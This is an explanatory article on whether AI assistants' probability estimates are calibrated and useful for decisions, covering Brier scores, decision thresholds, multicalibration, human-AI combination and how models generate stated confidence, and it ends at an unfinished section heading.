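# Probability Estimates from AI Assistants: When They Help People Decide and When to Rely on Them

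## What does it mean for an assistant's probability to be calibrated?

A probability estimate from an AI assistant is a number between 0% and 100% that a program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini gives when a user asks how likely something is. These programs run on large language models, which learn to continue a piece of writing by training on very large amounts of text, and they will give a percentage for almost any question. The percentage looks like one in a weather forecast, but meteorologists have compared their forecasts with the actual weather for decades, which is why people can use a "30% chance of rain." Meteorologists check whether their forecasts are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives many things a 70% probability, about 70% of them turn out to be true.

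### Three numbers in one conversation

Suppose a woman buying a flat is choosing between a fixed-rate and a variable-rate mortgage, and discusses the choice with an assistant in March. She asks how likely the central bank is to cut its main interest rate by the end of June, and the assistant writes 65%. She pastes in the fixed-rate contract and asks whether she could repay early without a fee. The assistant answers that she could and, when she asks how sure it is, writes 90%. Then she describes her job and family and asks how likely she is to sell the flat within five years, and the assistant writes 40%.

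The 65% is an event forecast, a probability that something will happen in the world. Nobody can look up the answer in March. To check the forecast, we have to wait until July, and the question has to be precise, because a cut that the bank announces in June and applies in July might or might not count. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, similarly points out that somebody has to decide how much water still counts as "no rain", and over which area.

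The 90% is answer confidence, a probability that the assistant's own answer is correct. The contract already either allows free early repayment or doesn't, and a lawyer could settle the question the same afternoon. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such questions with forecasting. A mathematics problem has no randomness, so a perfect system would always give the right answer with a confidence of 1.0, whereas markets and weather stay partly random however much the forecaster knows. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) separates answer confidence, which applies to one particular answer, from the model's uncertainty about the question, which is how widely its predictions spread over the possible answers. A measure of that spread does not give the probability that the chosen answer is right.

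The 40% is about one person, who in five years will either have sold the flat or still own it. It is hard to choose which other cases to compare with hers. She belongs to several groups, such as buyers her age, buyers in her city and buyers with her kind of employment contract, and the share who sell within five years will differ from one group to the next. Each share is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a class of similar cases. Philosophers and statisticians call the difficulty of choosing the class the reference class problem.

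### Calibration and resolution

The statistician Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), defined calibration with rain. Take all the days for which a forecaster said 30%. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rained on 30% of those days in the long run, and if the same agreement holds at the other values. In symbols, with p for the stated probability and y equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

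P(y = 1 | p) = p

For answer confidence, y = 1 means the answer is correct. Dawid saw an advantage in judging forecasts against the actual weather, because nobody has to know the "true" probability of rain on a given day, or even believe that there is one.

Höltgen asks how a prediction of 0.6 differs from one of 0.9 when the event either occurs or does not. The difference is hard to identify for a single event, but with a hundred events at each value, one expects roughly 60 to occur in the first case and 90 in the second. Höltgen therefore defines a finite set of forecasts as calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. Forecasts of 20%, 30% and 50% for three events are calibrated if exactly one of the three happens. This definition is looser than Dawid's because it pools forecasts of different sizes. Under either definition, a person who knows that a set of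 forecasts is calibrated knows how many of the events to expect but may not know which ones.

Two forecasters can both be calibrated even when one is much more useful. Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. Forecaster A says 30% every day. Forecaster B says 80% on 30 days, 24 of which are wet, and 8.6% on the other 70, 6 of which are wet. Both are calibrated, since 30 in 100 is 30%, 24 in 30 is 80%, and 6 in 70 is about 8.6%. But A gives a farmer deciding when to cut hay only the base rate, while B identifies 70 days that are very likely to be dry.

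Resolution is how far a forecaster's probabilities separate the cases that turn out true from the cases that do not. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) uses the old distinction between calibration and resolution to explain how a predictor that gives nearly the same number every time can be calibrated but useless. An assistant that attached "80% sure" to every answer and was right four times in five would be calibrated, but its users could not tell from the number which answers to double-check.

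### The Brier score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state anything other than what they thought. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the squared difference between forecast and outcome. For N yes-or-no events the form now in common use is:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, complete certainty in the wrong direction scores 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

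A's squared error is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 on each of the 30 wet days and 0.3² = 0.09 on each of the 70 dry days, for an average of 0.21. When B forecasts 80%, the squared error is 0.04 on each of the 24 wet days and 0.64 on each of the 6 dry days. When B forecasts 8.6%, it is about 0.835 on each of the 6 wet days and less than 0.01 on each of the 64 dry days. B's squared errors add up to about 10.3 over the 100 days, for an average of 0.103.

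Brier used nearly the same example, in which it rained on 3 of 10 days. A forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another would do best to say 30% every time. That strategy scored 0.42 under Brier's original formula, which gives twice the modern value because it adds the error on "rain" to the error on "no rain".

The score does what Brier wanted, and a line of algebra shows why. Say a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q and considers stating p. The score that the forecaster should expect is:

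q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p, so the forecaster cannot change it. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting their actual belief. If that belief is 70%, the expected score is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50%, and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule strictly proper when no other report does equally well. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which takes the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If the score is the plain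 distance between the forecast p and the outcome y, where lower is better, a forecaster with a belief of 70% should expect 0.42 from reporting it honestly and 0.30 from claiming certainty, so it does better by exaggerating. Under Brier's rule, a forecaster who reports only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself", because exaggerating worsens the expected score.

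### Taking the score apart

Calibration and resolution both affect the Brier score. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate them, in a split that *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) sets out. Group the forecasts by the probability stated. In each group let w be the share of all forecasts, p the stated probability and q the frequency with which the event occurred, and let ȳ be the base rate over the whole set. Then:

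Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty, and *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) derives them step by step. By the same algebra as before, the average squared error within a group is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where q is now an observed frequency instead of a belief. Averaging q(1 − q) over all the groups gives ȳ(1 − ȳ) minus the resolution term, which is the spread of the group frequencies around the base rate.

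The name "reliability" is misleading because the reliability term measures miscalibration, so its best value is zero. The uncertainty term depends only on the weather and equals the score of someone who always states the base rate, as A does.

Another forecaster, C, sorts the days just as B does but exaggerates, saying 95% where B says 80% and 2% where B says 8.6%.

| Forecaster | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Uncertainty | Brier score |
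|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B: 80% or 8.6% | 0 | 0.107 | 0.21 | 0.103 |
| C: 95% or 2% | 0.010 | 0.107 | 0.21 | 0.113 |

C is overconfident but still does far better than A. Someone who knew C's record could also correct its forecasts by reading 95% as 80%. Dawid mentions in the 1982 paper that if it rains on only 20% of the days to which a forecaster gives 30%, the listener might do best to read 30% as 20%. Adjusting probabilities by a formula fitted to the past record is called recalibration. It can't improve A's forecasts, which contain no information about particular days. How much B's advantage matters to a person depends on their decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting.

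Studies of language models often report a different figure, the expected calibration error. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins of similar probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (share of forecasts in the bin) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|

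A and B both have an expected calibration error of practically zero. C's is 0.09, because it is 15 points off on 30 days and nearly 7 points off on 70. This makes C the worst of the three, but the ranking is a poor guide to which one the farmer should listen to. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn that a model can push its expected calibration error toward zero by stating its overall accuracy every time, a trick that does not work on the Brier score. They add that the result depends on where the analyst draws the bins, and that papers rarely justify the choice. The measure is still useful for the narrow purpose of estimating how far wrong a user would go by taking the stated probabilities at face value.

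Brier scores can also mislead when they are compared across different sets of cases. In a desert where it rains on 2 days in 100, a forecaster who says 2% every day needs no skill to score about 0.02, which is five times better than B's score. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of cases.

### Why one outcome settles so little

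Suppose June ends and the central bank has not cut its rate. The mortgage buyer may feel that the 65% was wrong, but a calibrated forecaster who says 65% a hundred times should expect the event not to happen about 35 times. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, but it is still evidence about other forecasts. If one assistant had said 95% and another 5%, the lack of a cut would favor the second by 19 to 1. It would only slightly favor a forecast of 50% over one of 65%.

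A small set of forecasts is only a rough test of calibration. If a perfectly calibrated assistant says 70% on each of twenty unrelated questions, anywhere from 10 to 18 of the events occurring would be unsurprising. With a hundred questions, the range narrows to roughly 61 to 79. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) makes the general point that data can be used to measure the average outcome over a large enough class of cases, but not the probability of an individual case. If a model's forecasts imply a different average for that class, the model is wrong.

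Whether a forecaster counts as calibrated then depends on which cases are grouped together. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) imagines a place where wet and dry days strictly alternate and a forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated over all days, but not over the odd days alone, when it always rains. Something similar can easily happen with an assistant. Suppose it marks a hundred answers "80% sure", half of them on geography and half on tax law, and gets 48 of the geography answers and 32 of the tax answers right. Its confidence matches its accuracy over the hundred answers, but for someone who asks only about tax, the answers marked "80% sure" were right 64% of the time.

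Users will find little information about calibration in the developers' own documents. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public technical reports and model cards for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures, though OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had included some.

A fair test of calibration selects forecasts without looking at their outcomes. Dawid's 1982 theorem allows almost any selection of days that meets this condition. Without it, someone could select only the dry days and show that every forecast of rain was too high. A user who remembers an assistant's confident mistakes and forgets its confident successes is also selecting by outcome.

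In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid considers the strictest version of the fair tests, in which the forecaster must be calibrated on every class that someone could pick out using only the information the forecaster had, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Any two forecasters who pass all these tests on the same information must come to agree in the long run. This comes close to making individual probabilities objective, but the agreement holds only in the limit. A forecaster could change the forecasts for any finite number of people and still pass, so Dawid concludes that no single person has a definitive risk. The probabilities also depend on the information behind them.

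This matters most for estimates like the buyer's 40%. Dawid and Höltgen both discuss the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Höltgen presumes that the figure came from statistics on women with the same genetic mutation, and notes that other doctors might have used other categories. Adding detail does not settle which group to use. In Dawid's example, matching a man called Sam to others on age, sex, smoking and exercise gives a useful frequency, but each further characteristic shrinks the group until only Sam is left. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) uses this problem to argue against the idea that calibration within groups determines what a score means for each member. Anyone who knew the right reference class for a person could look up the frequency there and would not need the calibration.

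So the 40% is best read as applying to people who share the details the buyer typed in. If she adds that she is expecting a second child, the assistant may well raise its estimate to 55%, and both figures could come from perfectly calibrated sets of forecasts.

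## How does a probability help someone decide, and is calibration enough?

A man booking a trip can pay 60 euros extra for a flexible ticket, which will save him 400 euros if he has to cancel. He describes his job and family to an assistant and asks how likely he is to cancel. It answers 22%. He will probably go, but the flexible ticket may still be the better choice because it could save him much more than the extra 60 euros.

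### The decision threshold

The standard rule for such choices comes from weather forecasting. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, traces it to two papers by Allan Murphy, from 1966 and 1977. Suppose that protection costs C whatever happens, and prevents a loss of L if the bad event occurs. If the event has probability p, going without protection costs pL on average. Protection is cheaper when C is less than pL, which means when

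p > C/L

The ratio C/L is the decision threshold. For the ticket it is 60/400, or 15%. The man's forecast of 22% is higher, so he should buy. If people who get a forecast of 22% do cancel 22% of the time, the flexible ticket saves them 0.22 × 400 = 88 euros on average, which leaves them 28 euros ahead after its cost. If they cancel only 10% of the time, it saves them 40 euros on average and they lose 20.

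An error in the probability costs nothing if the stated probability and the true frequency q are on the same side of the threshold. If these people cancel 16% of the time, or 60%, the forecast is wrong but buying is still right. When the threshold lies between the stated probability and q, the error costs an average of L × |q − C/L|, which for q = 10% gives the 20 euros above. The rain forecaster in the previous section exaggerated, giving 95% instead of 80% and 2% instead of 8.6%. Someone with a threshold of 15% or 50% would make the same choices with the exaggerated forecasts as with the calibrated ones.

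A probability also supports choices that a plain prediction can't. "You'll probably go" fits a 5% chance of cancelling as well as a 40% chance, but the man should buy the flexible ticket only in the second case. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) compared two products of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts: a single detailed forecast, which either predicts an event or doesn't, and an ensemble of forecasts, which gives the event a probability equal to the share of forecasts that contain it. For rain of more than 5 mm in Europe in the summer of 2014, the ensemble was worth more at every ratio of cost to loss. Users with very low or very high thresholds would have done better acting on the base rate than on the single forecast.

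The same rule gives the Brier score a meaning in money. Set L = 1 and imagine users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the forecast is p, the users with thresholds below p pay for protection, which comes to p²/2 on average over all users. The rest, a share of 1 − p, lose 1 if the event happens (y = 1) and nothing if it doesn't (y = 0). The average expense is:

p²/2 + (1 − p)y = (p − y)²/2 + y/2

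With perfect foresight the users would still pay y/2, so the avoidable expense is half the squared error. Averaged over many events, it is half the Brier score. Palmer and Richardson report Murphy's version of the result, in which the base rate has a value of 0 and perfect foresight has a value of 1. The calibrated rain forecaster, who scored 0.103 where the base rate scored 0.21, gets 1 − 0.103/0.21, or about 0.51. Real users' thresholds are not spread evenly, though. Stephenson gives 10% as a typical threshold for users of weather warnings, and a forecaster with a good Brier score could still be poor at telling a 5% chance from a 15% chance.

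The rule minimizes the average loss, but some people care more about avoiding a very large one. Stephenson considers a month in which one freezing day is expected and protection costs a tenth of the damage. With a warning system of fixed skill, the average loss is lowest when it gives false alarms on 8% of the days without frost. A rate of 23% is best for keeping the total loss low in a bad month. By the same logic, a traveller who could not easily absorb a loss of 400 euros has reason to buy the flexible ticket at a probability somewhat below 15%.

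### What calibration guarantees

The man could adjust the assistant's forecast, for instance by treating 22% as 12%. If the assistant is perfectly calibrated, this can't help him on average, because no rule that uses only the forecast does better than acting as if the forecast were the true probability.

This is because, when the assistant is calibrated, the event happens in 22% of the cases where it gives 22%. A rule that uses only the number must treat all these cases alike. Whichever action it picks, the average result over the group equals the result calculated by taking 22% as the probability. The action with the best calculated result therefore also has the best average result. Choosing at random between actions can't beat it, because that gives a mixture of their results. The same holds for every other number the assistant gives, and a rule's overall result is the average over these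 groups.

Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, call this guarantee "no regrets". They pair it with "no surprises", which means that users' average loss matches what the forecasts led them to expect. Both hold for any costs and losses, so an assistant's developer doesn't need to know what its users are deciding. The converse is also true, which Gopalan and colleagues credit to Foster and Vohra (1998). If events forecast at 22% happen 10% of the time, anyone with a threshold between 10% and 22% would do better not to trust those forecasts.

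No real forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but a small calibration error does limited damage. When the threshold lies between the stated probability p and the true frequency q, the distance from q to the threshold is at most the distance from q to p. So for a choice between protecting and not protecting, the average loss from taking the forecasts at face value is at most L times the expected calibration error. The exaggerating rain forecaster had an error of 0.09, so nobody loses more than 9% of L per day on average by trusting it. The actual maximum is under 5%, because no single threshold falls in both of the gaps between its forecasts and the true frequencies.

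### Calibrated forecasts can differ in value

The guarantee is about how best to use a given forecaster, which may have very little information. Suppose the assistant gives every traveller a 22% chance of cancelling because 22% of all travellers cancel. Everyone buys the flexible ticket and gains 28 euros on average. A better-informed assistant might give half of them a 4% chance and the other half 40%, and also be calibrated. The first half would not buy the flexible ticket and would gain nothing. The second half would buy it and gain 100 euros on average, so the average gain across all travellers would rise to 50 euros.

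In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for everybody. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, apply his definition to calibrated forecasters. One forecaster is more informative than another if its users do at least as well in every possible decision problem. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) sets out several equivalent tests, including one that doesn't involve decisions. In that test, the more informative forecaster's probabilities must be a mean-preserving spread of the other's, as when forecasts of 22% split into equal numbers of 4% and 40%, which leaves the average unchanged.

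Many pairs of forecasters fail this test in both directions, so neither is better for everybody. The supplement to *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* contains an example with two calibrated systems, here called D and E, for an event that happens half the time. D gives 0% in a sixth of cases, 100% in another sixth, and 50% in the rest. E gives about 21% in half of all cases and about 79% in the other half. Their resolution is identical, and so is their Brier score. Put in terms of a ticket that saves 400 euros, the average gains are:

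| System | Ticket costs 100 more (threshold 25%) | Ticket costs 200 more (threshold 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| D | 117 | 33 |
| E | 108 | 58 |

Which system is better depends on the ticket price. When the threshold is 25%, E's lower forecast is just below it, so people who follow that forecast and don't buy save very little. When the threshold is 50%, buying and not buying are about equally good choices for two thirds of D's users.

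A miscalibrated forecaster can also be more useful than a calibrated one. Feng and colleagues imagine a place where it rains on half the days and compare two forecasters. The first always gives a 50% chance of rain and is perfectly calibrated. The second gives 0% or 100% on 99% of days and is always right on those days. On the remaining days, it gives 49% when it should give 51%, and 51% when it should give 49%. The second forecaster is miscalibrated, but no user would do worse with it than with the first, whatever the decision.

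Recalibration can therefore do harm if it discards information. Feng and colleagues tested six common recalibration methods on the weather and Bitcoin forecasts of four language models. Several methods made the forecasts less useful for decisions in a substantial share of the tasks, even where they reduced the expected calibration error. Some of the methods sort forecasts into bins and replace every forecast in a bin with the same number, which erases any real differences between them.

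### The average can hide a group that loses

Suppose again that travellers who get a forecast of 22% cancel 22% of the time. Half of them are freelancers, who cancel 34% of the time, and half are employees, who cancel 10%. Following the forecast still gains these travellers 28 euros each on average, as guaranteed, but the freelancers gain an average of 76 euros and the employees lose an average of 20.

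Multicalibration is a stronger requirement that deals with this problem. The forecaster has to be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as a standard of fairness. A multicalibrated assistant could not give the same 22% to both kinds of traveller, provided that some of the groups were defined by employment.

Someone has to draw up that list in advance and find enough data about each group. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, cite a bound on the number of past cases that the original method needs. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by about 45, and halving the smallest group's share of the population nearly triples it. Even with enough data, the guarantee covers groups, not individuals.

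### Calibration for a given set of decisions

Full calibration is also hard to check when a question has many possible answers. A model given a photograph of a skin lesion may return a probability for each disease. Checking its calibration fully would require collecting cases for every different list of probabilities it can produce, and the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of diseases. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed a weaker standard, decision calibration, which requires only the calibration relevant to a given set of decisions.

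The standard starts from a set of loss functions, each of which describes what every combination of action and outcome would cost some user. For each loss function in the set, and each rule for acting on the forecasts that is best under one of them, it requires that

average loss if outcomes followed the forecasts = average loss with the actual outcomes

Users can then work out the average loss from their decisions in advance, and they can't reduce it by switching to a rule designed for a different loss function in the set.

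The ticket example shows how much weaker this standard is. If every user has a threshold of 15%, the standard requires only that the forecasts above 15% be right on average as a group, and likewise those below. Suppose the assistant gives forecasts of 22% and 50% equally often, and the events happen 30% and 42% of the time, respectively. Both pairs average 36%, so the standard is met, and these users are right to buy in both cases. But a user outside this set with a threshold of 45% would buy at 50% and lose money on average. The standard also doesn't protect users in the set from every error. If the events happened 10% and 62% of the time instead, the average would still be 36%, but buying at 22% would be a mistake.

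Zhao and colleagues show that some familiar kinds of calibration are special cases of theirs. One of these, which applies to an assistant's confidence in its own answers, requires only that the probability attached to the most likely answer be calibrated. That is enough when a user either accepts the answer or sets it aside, and the loss from setting it aside is fixed and smaller than the loss from a wrong answer. It is not enough for a doctor, for whom mistaking a cancer for a mole is far worse than the reverse.

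For users who choose among a limited number of actions, Zhao and colleagues found a recalibration method that needs only moderately more data as the number of actions and possible answers grows. It led to better decisions than existing methods in tests on skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But according to *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024), decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with only two actions.

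### When the user knows something too

All these guarantees apply to decision rules that use only the forecast. People who consult an assistant usually also have some idea of their own, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that a perfectly calibrated probability can mislead them in that case.

Suppose the assistant gives 30% when the news reports a possible airline strike and 20% otherwise. Some travellers feel calm about their trip and others feel worried. When there is talk of a strike, the calm ones are mostly people who have checked that their own airline is not involved. The four combinations are equally common, and people cancel this often:

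| | Assistant gives 20% | Assistant gives 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Calm traveller | 18% | 10% |
| Worried traveller | 22% | 50% |

The assistant is calibrated, since each column averages to the number at its top. The travellers' feelings are also informative, because calm travellers cancel 14% of the time and worried ones 36%. With a threshold of 15%, the best policy is for worried travellers always to buy insurance and for calm travellers to buy it at 20% but not at 30%. This policy gains 45 euros on average, but hardly anyone would think of following it, because calm travellers would have to become less willing to insure against cancelling as the stated probability of cancelling rose. The best policy in which a higher number never makes people less willing to buy gains 42 euros.

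Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez showed that there are infinitely many cases like this, in which every such "monotone" policy falls short. This can happen even if the assistant's number is the exact probability given all the information the assistant has. The theorem doesn't establish how common such cases are, and in this example the shortfall is only 3 euros.

They instead propose a property called human alignment. A forecaster has it if the event never becomes less frequent when the assistant's number, the user's own confidence, or both go up. Some monotone policy is then at least as good as any other policy. If the property fails by at most α, the best monotone policy loses at most a fixed multiple of α compared with the best policy overall. For the ticket, that limit is 430α euros. The table violates the property by 8 points, between 18% and 10%, so the loss can be at most about 34 euros,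 far more than the actual loss of 3 euros.

One way to get human alignment is to make the forecaster multicalibrated over groups of users with different levels of confidence. The assistant would have to find out how worried the traveller is before giving a number. It could then give a calm traveller 18% or 10% and a worried one 22% or 50%, and each would only need to compare the number with the threshold.

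Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for such violations in existing data on 471 Americans who had judged paintings, sarcasm, photographs of cities and people's incomes with advice from a classifier. People with advice outperformed the classifier alone only in the city task, where the violations were smallest. But the four tasks differ in many other ways, so the size of the violations may not explain this result.

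*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a later experiment that controlled alignment directly. Players guessed the color of a card drawn from a pile of 65. They saw 21 of the cards, made a guess, and could revise it after seeing the probability of red from a perfectly calibrated AI. In the least aligned group, the experimenters skewed the visible cards so that, at any given AI probability, seeing more red cards was a sign that the pile contained fewer. Among players whose first guess was wrong, those in the better aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often.

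That comparison is imperfect because the groups also saw different selections of cards. A fourth group saw cards skewed in the same way as the least aligned group's, but the experimenters had adjusted the AI probabilities by multicalibration. The adjustment cut the largest violation from 20 points to 12, and players made the best final guess about 2 points more often. The evidence of improvement was weak for players whose first guess was wrong.

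### When a person and a model do better together

The ticket table also shows that a traveller gains more by using both the assistant's estimate and their own feelings than by using either alone. A traveller who relies only on the assistant always buys, since 20% and 30% are both above the threshold, and gains 40 euros on average. One who relies only on feelings buys only when worried and gains 42 on average. One who uses both gains 45. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) makes the general point that a rule which uses several calibrated forecasts together can beat every rule that uses only one.

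It also points out that knowing each forecast is calibrated doesn't tell the user what the forecasts mean together. Suppose the table instead showed calm travellers cancelling 10% of the time when the assistant gives 20% and 18% when it gives 30%, and worried travellers cancelling 30% and 42% of the time in the same two cases. The assistant is still calibrated, and calm and worried travellers still cancel 14% and 36% of the time overall. Now, though, the calm traveller should buy at 30% and not at 20%, the opposite of before. The paper's approach is to choose the rule that does best in the worst case consistent with what the user knows. For someone who knows only the averages, that rule is to buy when worried and ignore the assistant.

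Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, reach a similar conclusion about people who don't know how good a model is. In their main setup, both the person and the model get a noisy reading of some true quantity. A person who knew exactly how the readings relate to the truth could benefit from anything the model adds. One who is unsure how closely the model follows the truth can be certain of benefiting only under stricter conditions. It is enough that the model has at least some minimum relationship with the truth and that its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as the person's. If they do, a guaranteed improvement is possible only when

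γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's readings that is noise)

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the model's, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the model's reading and the truth. The more the errors vary together, the more accurate the model has to be, or the less accurate the person, before combining their judgments is sure to help.

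Byun and Wilder then measured the overlap for OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.22 on 43 social science survey experiments and 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. The ForecastBench figure may not generalize, because the human forecasts in the sample had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice that of always answering 50%. Of the prompts meant to make the model's errors less like people's, only an instruction to argue against the consensus lowered the correlation on ForecastBench, to 0.50. On the survey experiments, the same instruction made the correlation negative but made the model's predictions less accurate. Combining those predictions with the human ones still reduced the error from 0.0052, the lowest possible using the human predictions alone, to 0.0049.

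## How does an assistant arrive at a probability?

When the mortgage buyer asked how sure the assistant was about early repayment, it wrote "90%" the same way it wrote everything else, by choosing one piece of text after another. Researchers can also extract a probability from a model without asking for one, and the result often differs from the written figure. For event forecasts, such as the 65% for a rate cut, developers have built software around the model to search the news, combine several estimates and adjust the result.

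### Where a number can come from

A language model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score for every token it knows and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In a multiple-choice test, the probabilities of the answer tokens serve as the model's confidence in each option. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models factual questions with options numbered 1 to 4 and read off the probability of each digit just after the word "Answer:". They then divided the scores by a constant chosen to minimize the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on 1,000 other questions. With two options and a constant of 2, for example, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so a probability of 90% becomes 75%.

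Next-word probabilities are harder to use in conversation. "You can repay early" and "There is no fee" give the buyer the same answer, but the model divides its probability between them. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning ends with "so no fee applies", the next-word probability of "no" is close to 100%, whatever doubts came up earlier. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared next-word probabilities with written confidence in models that reason this way. Written confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones in four of seven comparisons.

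A probability can also come from how often a model gives the same answer to a repeated question. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so their answers can differ. If eight out of ten answers to the buyer's question are "no fee", the agreement is 80%. Each extra attempt takes more computation, and a model that has learned a common mistake will repeat it. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared each answer to 100 trivia questions with three more attempts. All three agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of another's eight. Written confidence predicted correctness better than agreement did, though the comparison is rough because there were so few errors.

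A probe reads the model's internal state, the thousands of numbers that it computes while processing text. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, recorded these numbers just before two models answered 10,000 trivia questions, and fitted the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of internal numbers, and the weights w and b are chosen to predict whether the answer is right. On four sets of factual questions, the probe's expected calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the written confidence. Asked for the first British city to be a European City of Culture, one model answered York and wrote 85%. The probe gave 66%. (The right answer is Glasgow.)

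The probe mainly detected which questions the model could answer. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it rated the right one higher only about 65% of the time. On mathematics problems, its probabilities were no longer calibrated.

Chat users normally see only the verbalized probability, the one the model writes out. Some developer interfaces also supply next-word probabilities, while a probe requires access to the model itself. Users can imitate repeated sampling by asking the same question in several new conversations.

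The verbalized probability also depends on how the user asks for it. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.13 between the confidence models gave in two different formats. Meyer and colleagues found smaller changes when they kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence in equivalent wordings. The stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 points on average, which moved 4% to 9% of the answers across a decision threshold of 80%.

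### What the written number reflects

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that models assess their answers while producing them, rather than making up a plausible percentage when someone asks. The evidence comes from altering and blocking signals inside models. The models stored the assessment at the position just after the answer and retrieved it when they had to write a number. The stored assessment also contained information that was missing from the next-word probabilities.

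Kumaran's later study, on commitment, examined what this assessment is about. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. It was then shown its answer again and had to either commit to it, in which case a fictitious user would receive it, or reply "I don't know". The researchers told the model about this choice only after it had rated its confidence.

Researchers can test a model's confidence by checking how often it is higher for an answer the model committed to than for one it withheld, and how often it is higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. Across eight models, written confidence was higher for the committed answer more often than it was for the right answer, by 16 percentage points on average. Next-word probabilities did about equally well in both comparisons.

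This gap could appear even if the written confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. For example, if a model withheld every answer below 60% confidence, its confidence would predict its choices perfectly but correctness imperfectly. To test for this, Kumaran removed the part of the written confidence that next-word probabilities could predict. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, what remained still picked out the committed answer 64% of the time in the median test, but it picked out the right answer only 49% of the time, no better than guessing. The test assumes that next-word probabilities capture most of what a model's confidence can reveal about correctness, which is less plausible for reasoning models.

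Kumaran also fitted probes to the internal state of Google's Gemma 4 just after it answered, before any mention of withholding the answer. The probes identified the answer the model had given 94% of the time and the correct answer 66% of the time.

The 90% on the mortgage contract may therefore be a better guide to whether the assistant would stand by its reading than to whether the reading is right. The two are related, since every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. All the test questions had known answers, so the finding applies less directly to the 65% for a rate cut.

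*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the confidence that 30 models express in words with their internal confidence, and finds that the two are only weakly related on average. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated numbers to a small group of components that raise the written confidence whether or not the answer is correct.

### How training changes the number

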